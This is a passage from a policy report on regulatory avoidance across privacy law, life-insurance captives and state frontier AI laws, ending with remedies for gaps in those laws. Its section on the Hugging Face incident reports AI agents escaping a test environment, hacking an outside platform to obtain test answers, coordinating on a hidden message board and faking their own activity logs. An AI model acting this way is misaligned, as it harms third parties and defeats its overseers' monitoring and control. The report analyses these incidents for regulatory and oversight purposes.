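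Leaving a state does not always end a company's legal problems there. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet, said in 2020 that it was closing its Illinois customers' accounts. A lawsuit in Illinois continued because the state's privacy law protects the people in the photos, not just the customers who search for them. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed, among other things, not to sell Illinois state and local agencies access to its database for five years.

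### Companies that applied California's rules nationwide

Other companies did more than California's privacy act required. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the act's main rights to customers throughout the United States. Mozilla said the following month that Firefox users anywhere could ask it to delete the technical data the browser collects about how they use it.

Microsoft's decision probably cost it little. It had already extended the main rights in Europe's 2018 privacy law to customers worldwide, so it had systems for handling their requests. A company that limits these rights to Californians has to check where each person lives and keep two sets of procedures. For many businesses, that costs more than giving everyone the same rights.

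These announcements don't show how well the companies kept their promises, and they come from companies that advertise their respect for privacy. Data brokers earn money from the information people would ask them to delete, so extending deletion rights to the whole country would cost them more than it would cost these companies. Microsoft and the brokers faced the same California law, so their responses probably differed more because of their business models than because of the law's wording.

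### What carries over to AI developers

The biometric cases suggest that developers are more likely to withhold a feature than to leave a state. A developer could easily keep one internal model away from its New York staff, much as Meta withheld its filters. A safety framework is more like Microsoft's system for privacy requests. The developer writes it once for the whole company, so excluding a state would save little.

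Companies that offered biometric features in Illinois faced the threat of private lawsuits, which the AI laws mostly lack. Facebook settled one such lawsuit for $650 million, about forty times the $16 million maximum penalty in the earlier example of a New York developer that files nothing for a year. An AI developer therefore has much less reason to leave Illinois than a company that scans faces.

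Privacy regulators' approach to labels carries over only partly to frontier AI laws. Regulators can treat terms such as "substantially modified" and "primary purpose" as they treat "sale", by looking past the developer's description to what actually happened. An assessor can compare a developer's legal position with its advertising, as CalPrivacy did with ROR Partners. A company that tells customers its new model is a major advance will struggle to convince the state that the update was minor. This approach is less useful for the compute threshold, because a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below 10^26 however its developer describes it.

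CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2025-01* (2025) says that some data brokers "hide the ball" by using unlisted trade names or relying on a parent company's registration. California requires each legal entity that qualifies as a broker to register separately. An assessor who finds a parent company on New York's or Illinois's list of AI developers should likewise check which company trained the model and whether that company has filed.

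The rates of missing registration among data brokers do not carry over to large AI developers. The 291 brokers missing from California's register were 39 percent of the total, but they included companies that had closed, changed business or fallen outside the definition, as well as violators. There are perhaps six large AI developers, so a single missing company would be 17 percent of the group, whatever the reason for its absence. An assessor can investigate each developer individually, which would be hard for any regulator to do with 750 brokers.

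AI developers are also easier to find than data brokers, because most sell well-known products and publicize their models. The exception is a developer that trains a frontier model only for its own use. It would not show up in a comparison of registers, just as a broker that has never registered in any state would not. An assessor would have to start instead from other evidence, such as large purchases of chips or computing time.

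## What insurance regulation shows about avoidance

An insurer's home state does most of the supervising, so a corporate group can choose a new insurer's main supervisor by choosing where to set it up. Companies under state privacy laws mostly lack this choice. Life insurers have used theirs to move obligations to lightly regulated companies in their own groups. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) found that these obligations grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012.

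### How an insurer's home state came to matter

In 1869 the US Supreme Court held that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left regulation of the business to the states. The Court reversed that position in 1944, but a year later Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which returned most insurance regulation to the states. State regulators cooperate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which can propose model rules (Insurance Journal's *Lawsky*, 2014) but cannot make law.

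An insurer that sells policies in 40 states needs a license in each, but the 40 regulators don't each examine its finances in full. The home state takes the lead in judging whether the insurer can pay its claims, and the others largely rely on that work. This avoids duplication, but a lenient home-state regulator can put policyholders in the other 39 states at risk.

A captive is an insurer owned by the firm or group whose risks it insures. A trucking company might own one to cover its own accidents instead of buying outside insurance. If the captive runs short of money, the loss falls mainly on the trucking company. The NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* page calls captives owned by life insurers "fundamentally different" from such self-insurance. Policyholders depend on these captives but may never have heard of them.

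### Reserves and the rules that raised them

A reserve is the amount an insurer records as owed for future claims, and the insurer must hold assets to match it. A 40-year-old who buys 20 years of life insurance usually pays the same premium every year, although the risk of death rises with age. The customer overpays at first and underpays later, so the insurer must set aside some of the early premiums. State rules, known as statutory accounting, require insurers to calculate the reserve from cautious assumptions about deaths and investment income. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which companies use for their ordinary accounts, stay closer to the expected cost and usually produce a smaller reserve.

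In the 1990s some insurers found a way to reduce their statutory reserves. *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* (Harrington, 2015) explains that an insurer could charge a low premium but keep a contractual right to raise it to a much higher maximum in extraordinary circumstances. Using the maximum to calculate the reserve made the insurer's future income look larger, which made the reserve smaller. The NAIC responded with two rules that required much larger reserves: Regulation XXX in 2000, for term life insurance, and Regulation AXXX in 2003, for certain universal life policies with guaranteed coverage. Insurers went on to avoid these rules, which were themselves partly a response to earlier avoidance.

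South Carolina offered a way around reserve requirements in 2002, when it let life insurers set up captives to take over obligations from affiliated companies. Twenty-six states eventually adopted a version of this law, according to Koijen and Yogo. A captive in Vermont needed only $250,000 in equity and could count a bank's letter of credit as an asset. States competed for captives because they brought jobs and tax revenue. The home state took little risk, because a failed captive's obligations went back to the insurer that had sold the policies, and ultimately to the guaranty funds of the states where that insurer had sold them.

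### How the transfer worked

In a supplement, Koijen and Yogo give a simplified example. An insurer starts with $10 in bonds and no debts, then sells policies for $100. Statutory rules require a reserve of $110, while GAAP requires $90.

1. After the sale, the insurer has $110 in assets and a reserve of $110, so it has no equity left.
2. It transfers the policies to a captive in the same group and pays the captive $100.
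3. The captive puts $90 of bonds in a trust and obtains a letter of credit for up to $20, which is a bank's promise to pay if necessary. Together they supply the $110 of security that the insurer's home state demands.
4. The captive follows looser rules and records a reserve of only $90. It has $10 in cash left over, which it can pay to the parent company as a dividend.

| | Insurer before the transfer | Insurer after | Captive after | Both after |
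|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $110 | $10 | $100 | $110 |
| Reserve | $110 | $0 | $90 | $90 |
| Equity | $0 | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The two companies together have the same $110 and have promised customers the same benefits, but their reported equity has risen from zero to $20.

Suppose the captive pays the spare $10 to its parent, and the claims then cost $105. Ignoring investment income, the trust covers the first $90 and the bank pays the other $15. If the bank can recover that $15 from the parent, the group bears the loss, and the arrangement's safety depends on the parent's ability to pay. Without the transfer, the insurer would have had $110 of its own to pay the claims.

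### How far the practice spread

Reinsurance is insurance that one insurer buys from another, and insurers must list their reinsurance agreements in yearly filings. Koijen and Yogo used the filings for 2002 to 2012, which give each reinsurer's name and location and show whether it belongs to the insurer's group. They counted a reinsurer as a "shadow reinsurer" if it was affiliated with the insurer, was exempt from the normal reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state, and had no rating from A.M. Best, an agency that grades insurers' financial strength. This definition excludes captives that regulators had authorized on normal terms.

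In 2012, only 78 of 521 companies used shadow reinsurers, but they had 48 percent of the market. They passed 25 cents of every dollar they insured to those reinsurers, up from 2 cents in 2002. Of the reinsurance between companies in the same group, the share that went to South Carolina and Vermont rose from almost nothing to 19 percent, and the share that went to Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands rose from 9 to 46 percent. Reinsurance between unrelated companies did not shift this way, which is good evidence that groups chose these places for their rules or taxes. Any other local advantage should have attracted unrelated reinsurance too.

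At MetLife, then the largest American insurance group by assets, the main New York company had passed on a net $39.1 billion in liabilities by 2012, nearly three times its own capital. A captive in Barbados had taken on $28.4 billion, and only $5.7 billion had left the group.

The new reserve rules do not explain all of the growth. Regulations XXX and AXXX never applied to annuities, which pay customers a regular income, yet the annuity obligations insurers passed to affiliates grew from $91 billion in 2007 to $197 billion in 2012. Koijen and Yogo suggest that insurers were trying to smooth their reserves during the financial crisis. Offshore captives can also reduce federal taxes, and the two economists could not separate that benefit from the effect of lighter capital rules using public data.

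### New York's 2013 investigation

New York's Department of Financial Services investigated these deals for nearly a year and published its report in June 2013. The department used the state's insurance law to demand information from every life insurer based in New York. Of the 80 insurers it examined, 17 had shifted risks to affiliates subject to lower requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *NY faults 17 life insurers for shifting risks*.

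Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers’ Use of ‘Shadow Insurance’ Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013) reports that the deals came to at least $48 billion. Parent companies had guaranteed many of them, so the risk had never left the group. Insurers had not disclosed these guarantees in their annual statements for about $38 billion of the total. Some other states accepted weak security, such as a parent's bare promise to pay or a letter of credit that the bank had to honor only under certain conditions. Most states also kept captives' finances confidential, so regulators elsewhere could not see how much money backed the policies.

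Benjamin Lawsky, who led the department, called this a "regulatory race to the bottom" and urged other states to consider a moratorium on new deals. His department had stopped approving similar deals in October 2011. MetLife had already decided in May 2013 to bring an offshore captive back to the United States. Lawsky (2013) welcomed the move because the captive would face stronger rules there. An NAIC study group later recommended more disclosure but no moratorium.

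The department's report showed that insurers had weakened their safety margins and concealed part of the arrangement. This is a less serious charge than failing to pay claims, and the report did not cite any policyholder whose claim had gone unpaid.

### Were the reserve rules excessive?

Insurers replied that the required reserves were too large, so captives released money that policyholders did not need. Harrington makes this case in a study paid for by the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's main trade association. Regulators' tables of death rates were cautious and rarely updated, although people were living longer. Harrington also disputes that captives escaped scrutiny. Regulators in both the insurer's home state and the captive's had to approve each deal, rating agencies assessed it, and the banks that issued letters of credit had their own money at stake. Most insurers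 that used captives had fairly high ratings.

Some of Koijen and Yogo's estimates support the industry's position. In their model of the life insurance market, the average company that used shadow insurance would have raised its prices by about 10 percent without it. The industry would have sold about 7 percent less life insurance, a drop of $6.8 billion a year. Customers therefore seem to have received part of the savings from shadow insurance.

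The ratings are weaker evidence. Koijen and Yogo found no relation between an insurer's rating and its use of shadow insurance, which could mean either that captives were safe or that the rating agencies failed to account for their risks.

Iowa later published accounts for eight captives. Under the rules for ordinary insurers, six had significantly negative equity, and the eight together were $2.7 billion short in 2014. But the shortfall depends on the same reserve rules that the industry considered excessive, so it does not settle the argument either. Koijen and Yogo estimated that shadow insurance made the average company using it 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years. They had to assume that captives had no equity under the ordinary rules and that the transferred business was as risky as the rest. They acknowledged that public data could not show whether captives added danger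 or merely offset inefficient requirements.

The dispute was over whether captives went against the law's intent, which is the second of Yew and colleagues' three tests for "avoision". Captives easily met the other two, since regulators had approved them and they saved money. An AI developer that considers a duty pointless may make the same argument as the insurers. But even if a rule is excessive, avoiding it helps only the companies able to do so, while changing it would help everyone.

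### New rules and the move offshore

The NAIC both restricted captives and relaxed the reserve rules. In December 2014 it adopted Actuarial Guideline 48, which applied only to captives for XXX and AXXX policies, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC Adopts New Rules for Insurance Captive Companies*. From January 2015, an insurer could get full credit for a new deal only if high-quality assets backed a realistic estimate of the reserve. If that estimate were $95 in the earlier example, the captive would need $95 in cash and sound bonds and could use a letter of credit only for the remaining $15.

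Principle-based reserving went further. It replaces much of the fixed formula with estimates based partly on an insurer's own experience. This narrows the gap between the statutory reserve and the expected cost, so an insurer has less to gain from a captive. It could not start until at least 42 states with 75 percent of the relevant premiums had adopted it, and it took effect in 2017. EY (2025) reports that regulators extended it to most annuities from January 2026, with a three-year phase-in.

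Regulators then turned their attention to reinsurers in places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands. Many of the deals involve annuities, and the offshore reinsurer may hold a smaller reserve than American rules would require. In August 2025 the NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 55, which requires insurers to test whether the assets behind such deals would be enough in moderately bad conditions.

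The new guideline uses a sliding scale, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Summer 2025 National Meeting Highlights Asset Adequacy Testing for Reinsurance* (2025). It covers any deal above $5 billion made since 2016, and smaller deals that are large relative to the insurer's reserves. A $600 million deal is covered if the insurer has $5 billion in reserves, because it exceeds 10 percent of reserves, but would normally be exempt if the insurer had $20 billion. The guideline also covers some deals with unaffiliated reinsurers, including cases where the insurer's group owns as little as 1 percent of the reinsurer.

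At first, insurers only had to report the results. Fred Andersen of Minnesota's Department of Commerce described any findings as "the start of a conversation with the company", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC committee unanimously passes reinsurance asset-testing guideline*. About 80 insurers filed their first reports in the second quarter of 2026. According to Willkie's *NAIC Report 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026), regulators' early impression was that business sent to reinsurers without normal authorization came mostly from newer, fairly small annuity companies that promised customers aggressive rates. Regulators still wanted to know why insurers were using offshore and captive reinsurance.

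By August 2026 members of an NAIC committee believed "immediate action is needed". The committee asked for a new capital charge on business sent outside "reciprocal jurisdictions", places whose insurance supervision American regulators recognize. The charge would reflect the capital an insurer would need if it had to take the policies back. Regulators aim to introduce it by the end of 2027.

The change would affect business sent to the Cayman Islands (Kent, 2026, *US regulators seek tighter rules for offshore life reinsurance*), and reinsurers there have asked the NAIC to reconsider (Kent, 2026, *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules*). Bermuda is already a reciprocal jurisdiction, so the charge would not apply there. The insurer CNO recently moved its third block of reserves in three years to its Bermuda captive (Rosanes, 2026, *CNO moves Colonial Penn reserves to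 Bermuda in third captive deal*). That alone is not evidence of avoidance, but a charge that applied in the Cayman Islands and not in Bermuda would give other insurers a reason to move reserves to Bermuda too.

### The tools regulators developed

Insurance regulators have four main tools against avoidance within groups and between states.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts model laws, which bind insurers only in states that adopt them. The states with frontier AI laws have no such body and have copied from one another instead.

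The NAIC accredits state insurance departments that meet common standards, which include the state's adoption of certain model laws. Other states rely on an accredited department's examinations. If a state lost its accreditation, insurers based there could face extra examinations by other states, so they have a reason to want their regulator to meet the standards.

The standards concern "multistate" insurers, so a captive that sold nothing to the public could fall outside them even if it backed policies across the country. In December 2013, an NAIC panel considered treating some life insurers' captives as multistate insurers, which worried officials in Delaware, a leading home for captives (Harmon 2013, *NAIC Panel Considers Defining Some Captives as Multistate Insurers*).

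Under insurance holding-company laws, an insurer that belongs to a group must register with its home regulator and disclose its affiliates and its dealings with them. The regulator reviews large transactions within the group before they happen, and a change of control needs its approval. The New York and Illinois AI laws require large developers to list their owners, but no regulator has to approve a restructuring.

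The NAIC's model act on holding companies defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. Anyone with at least 10 percent of the voting shares is presumed to have control unless they persuade the regulator otherwise. The AI statutes leave "control" undefined, so an Attorney General would have to prove control.

The definition that Mayer Brown quotes also excludes two kinds of power. One is power that comes from an ordinary contract for goods or nonmanagement services, so supplying an AI lab's chips would not by itself amount to control. The other is power that comes only from holding an office, so two companies would not be affiliates just because they have the same chief executive.

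### Why AI developers have less room to do this

New York gave its frontier AI law to the department that investigated shadow insurance, so the new office can draw on colleagues who have examined why a group set up a particular subsidiary. But the office will have less power than those colleagues had. The department used a law about insurers to demand information in 2013, and the RAISE Act includes no power like the one the department used to refuse new captive deals.

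The comparison fails most clearly on the choice of a home state. When a life insurer moved obligations to a captive in Vermont, Vermont's rules determined the captive's reserve for policies sold nationwide. An AI developer cannot choose a home state whose license the others must accept. The three laws don't require a license, and Vermont could not attract developers by offering to excuse them from duties they owe to New York. The nearest equivalent is Illinois's clause on federal substitutes, but Illinois decides which standards qualify.

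Insurers also had more to gain from avoidance. A captive could free large amounts of capital, while an AI developer that avoids the state laws mainly saves the cost of documents, registration and an audit. The growth of shadow insurance is therefore poor evidence of how many AI developers will restructure.

Insurance regulation suggests that outsiders need records of dealings between affiliates to notice avoidance. Koijen and Yogo could trace insurers' transfers to affiliates because insurers had to list their reinsurance agreements, including those with affiliates. None of the three AI laws requires developers to list the training work that one affiliate does for another. An assessor who suspects that a group has split a training run between its companies will have to ask for the contracts and computing bills between them.

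## Reading the early filings and first enforcement cases

Outsiders can learn much less about AI developers than Koijen and Yogo could about insurers. California has no register of covered developers, and it keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential. SB 53 had also been in force for only eleven months by early December 2026. An assessor can read the documents that developers publish on their websites and follow a few disputes about them, almost all of which involve OpenAI. This is far too little evidence to estimate how common avoidance is, and it is skewed because a company that publishes a lot gives its critics more to check.

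### Who has published what

Anthropic and OpenAI both act as though SB 53 applies to them. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, a system for rating dangerous abilities. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

A company can accept that a law covers it without accepting that the law covers a particular model. Anthropic says most of its models used no more than 10^26 operations, so the lack of a transparency report for one of those models would not be a breach. In its public replies to critics, described below, OpenAI defends its compliance but doesn't mention how much compute any model used.

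Google also has a framework, but it published the first version in 2024, when no state required one, so the document alone doesn't show that Google considers itself covered. The same caution applies to the 12 company frameworks that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored shortly before SB 53 took effect. One came from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, but its framework doesn't show that Cohere has trained a frontier model or earned $500 million.

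It is harder still to name a developer that should have published a framework and didn't, because developers keep most compute figures secret and private companies rarely publish their revenue. If a well-funded lab such as Safe Superintelligence has no framework on its website, it may have too little revenue to need one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

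SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, therefore predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. A watchdog group and journalists did raise the first public allegations.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a longer study of the law, *Trust but Verify*, in November 2026. In the view of Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), California still has to decide some basic matters, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and they want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One writer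 has since moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic and an adviser to the project to OpenAI, so the group knows the law unusually well but is not very detached from it.

### Signs of avoidance in a filing

An assessor can look for several warning signs in a developer's documents. Each could have an innocent explanation, and usually only internal records can show whether that explanation is true.

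| What the assessor sees | Possible innocent explanation | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model has no transparency report | It is below the compute threshold, or is a minor update | Compute logs and the developer's rule on modifications |
| The framework defines a danger very narrowly | The developer wanted a test it could measure | Earlier drafts, and cases the definition excluded |
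| Large parts of a document are missing | They contain trade secrets or security details | The unredacted version |
| A danger threshold rises between versions | Better tests showed that the old one was wrong | Test results that the developer had when it made the change |
| Reports follow a different framework from the one the law requires | The developer carried out both assessments but published one | Internal assessments for each model |

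Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. On April 1 the developer raises the threshold to 60 percent, and on April 10 it releases a model that scores 50 percent without the safeguards. The dates and thresholds are observed conduct, but a reader can only infer that the developer raised the threshold in order to release the model. That inference is much stronger if the developer already had the 50 percent score on April 1, and weaker if outside experts had recommended the change in January.

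Assessors should save dated copies of every framework, because a developer can replace the version on its website. Redactions are easier to check later because SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted text for five years, according to a compliance guide on JD Supra. The Attorney General could compare that text with the published version during that period.

Vague wording is the most common problem and the least useful as evidence of avoidance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored 8 percent. These scores don't measure compliance, since SB 53 does not require most of what the criteria cover. But a framework with few definite commitments is hard to violate. OpenAI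 has faced complaints partly because its documents contain promises specific enough to check.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but rated it High as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out.

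Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release had violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 doesn't itself require them, but it penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

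OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the system card, where it had tried to clarify its meaning. According to OpenAI, a high cyber risk requires the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long stretches. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

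| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber risk | High cyber risk together with long-range autonomy |
| Did the model trigger them? | Yes | No |
| What would show a breach | The safeguards were missing at release | The safeguards were missing and the model had long-range autonomy |

The dispute is about both the framework's wording and the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

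OpenAI based its finding on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nolan reports that the company acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI assumed the worst about hacking because it couldn't exclude the danger, yet it assumed that the model lacked autonomy because its tests hadn't demonstrated it. In the system card, OpenAI also credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" during hacking tasks. OpenAI could fairly answer that working for a long time on an assigned task is different from operating independently, and that the two dangers may call for different standards of proof. But its framework would have been easier to defend if it had stated those standards in advance.

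If the system card narrowed the framework rather than just explaining what it had always meant, OpenAI made a material change and had to publish the updated framework and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI published the narrower reading at the same time as the model that benefited from it, but no public evidence shows that it adopted the reading to benefit the model.

According to the California State Assembly analysis of the final bill, the ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI would have no such exemption if it broke its own framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required, although an honest mistake might reduce the fine.

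The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts had again raised concerns about the same safeguards after OpenAI's models attacked another company. By early December no fine, ruling or official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex had become public, which neither clears OpenAI nor suggests that the state found a violation.

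### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September 2026, and these depend less on interpretation. OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all released after the framework.

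OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework instead. It openly rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

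That answer doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them. If so, it kept its promise to assess its models, and the remaining dispute is whether its transparency reports summarized those assessments adequately. If it never assigned them, it probably broke its framework, and calling that framework an explanation of other practices would not make its commitments optional. An assessor would have to ask for the internal assessments to find out. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty in California would be $3 million.

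OpenAI had a good reason to write a separate, newer framework for regulators, since the four categories in it match those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Still, having two frameworks could let a company keep its strictest promises in a voluntary document and put weaker ones in the document that the state can enforce. OpenAI seems to have done the opposite for loss of control, which appears only in the framework for regulators.

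### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw.

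The agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a hidden message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar, separate incidents soon afterward.

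The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, does not believe the law required OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of that office told legislators on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is plainly right for most kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody stole a model's weights, no catastrophe followed, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. This gap was known. The California State Assembly analysis lists a late amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. When the bill passed, Winshell (2025) wrote in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that companies would have to report hacking incidents only where physical harm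 occurred.

The remaining kind, deception of the developer, is harder to decide. Faking activity logs deceives the people who monitor a model. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into deceiving their own developer. The fact that the agents were taking a test may therefore not be enough for the exclusion to apply. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Hundreds of agents carrying out an unauthorized attack while concealing their activity is some evidence of that, although stealing test answers is itself far from a catastrophe.

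Snow's statement came on August 10, before the public knew about the faked logs. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their independent account around the same time. It is not public whether Snow's office knew about the logs when it made the statement, or whether it looked at the matter again afterward. Its conclusion is defensible, but an assessor shouldn't treat it as a ruling on what "deception" covers.

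There is no evidence that OpenAI relabeled an event to escape a report, so none of this amounts to avoidance by classification. The company itself disclosed the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that on August 21 it also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The extension would cover incidents that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This includes the Hugging Face attack, but not an agent that escapes its controls and stays within OpenAI's own systems.

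The independent account also has limits. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An assessor can rely on such a report for what the agents did, but not for when OpenAI's managers knew of the problem, which would matter most for a reporting deadline.

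### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and at the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice added that the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court.

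California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27. The other incidents, more than 50, were not necessarily violations of SB 53. The law doesn't require developers to tell the public about incidents, and most of the 80 may have fallen below the reporting threshold, as the state believes the Hugging Face attack did.

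The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. The state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Smalley, 2026; Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent report and its notices to affected organizations. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet decided the case.

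Xinhua and Smalley report that the claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and neither account mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute.

The older laws have advantages over SB 53, so the state's choice to use them doesn't show that SB 53 was useless here. They let the state ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI, return money to those who lost it and take away profits, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. They would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, but the total could be higher because courts can count each misleading communication separately.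 In 2022, under similar rules, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

These older laws matter for avoidance mainly because they have no compute or revenue threshold, so a developer below both thresholds in the frontier statutes could face the same claims. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar approach by other states, in which a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the incident may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. If California wins, a developer will gain less by staying outside the frontier statutes. A loss may show that general laws are a poor substitute for a duty to report.

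### New York and Illinois

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, about seven weeks before its law takes effect. The Department of Financial Services' new office handles registration, and the Attorney General has set up an AI unit to enforce the rest of the law, as EconoTimes reported. No registrant appears to have been publicly named by early December. There is no public sign of an Illinois filing either, and developers don't have to register there until January 1, 2027.

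When New York publishes its list, an assessor can compare it with what developers have said in California. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident in its compliance with "frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The compute and revenue tests are nearly the same in both states, so a company that accepts large-developer status in California could be missing from New York's list for only a few reasons. It might have no model in New York, or it might have registered under another legal entity. It might also have filed a form that the state hasn't yet posted, so an assessor who finds a name missing in the first weeks of January should ask the office before drawing any conclusion.

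## Choosing remedies for the gaps that remain

Lawmakers could close most of the remaining gaps by changing a few words in each statute. But a broader definition also covers some companies that pose little risk, and a more flexible one makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

| Gap | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Control" has no definition, so a backer's revenue may not count | Presume control above a stated share of the votes | Passive investors have to disprove control |
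| A group takes artificial steps to stay outside the law | A general anti-avoidance clause | Ordinary restructuring may come under suspicion |
| A model distilled from a frontier model isn't covered | Count the teacher's compute | Outsiders rarely know the teacher's figure |
| One company continues another's training | Treat a large modification as the modifier's own model | Developers can stop just below the line |
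| A well-funded lab has few sales | A spending test | The test weakens as chips get cheaper |
| A dangerous model used little training compute | Let an agency designate it | Developers can't predict coverage |
| Smaller developers escape the main fines | Extend the fines to them | More legal risk for startups |

### Defining control and blocking artificial steps

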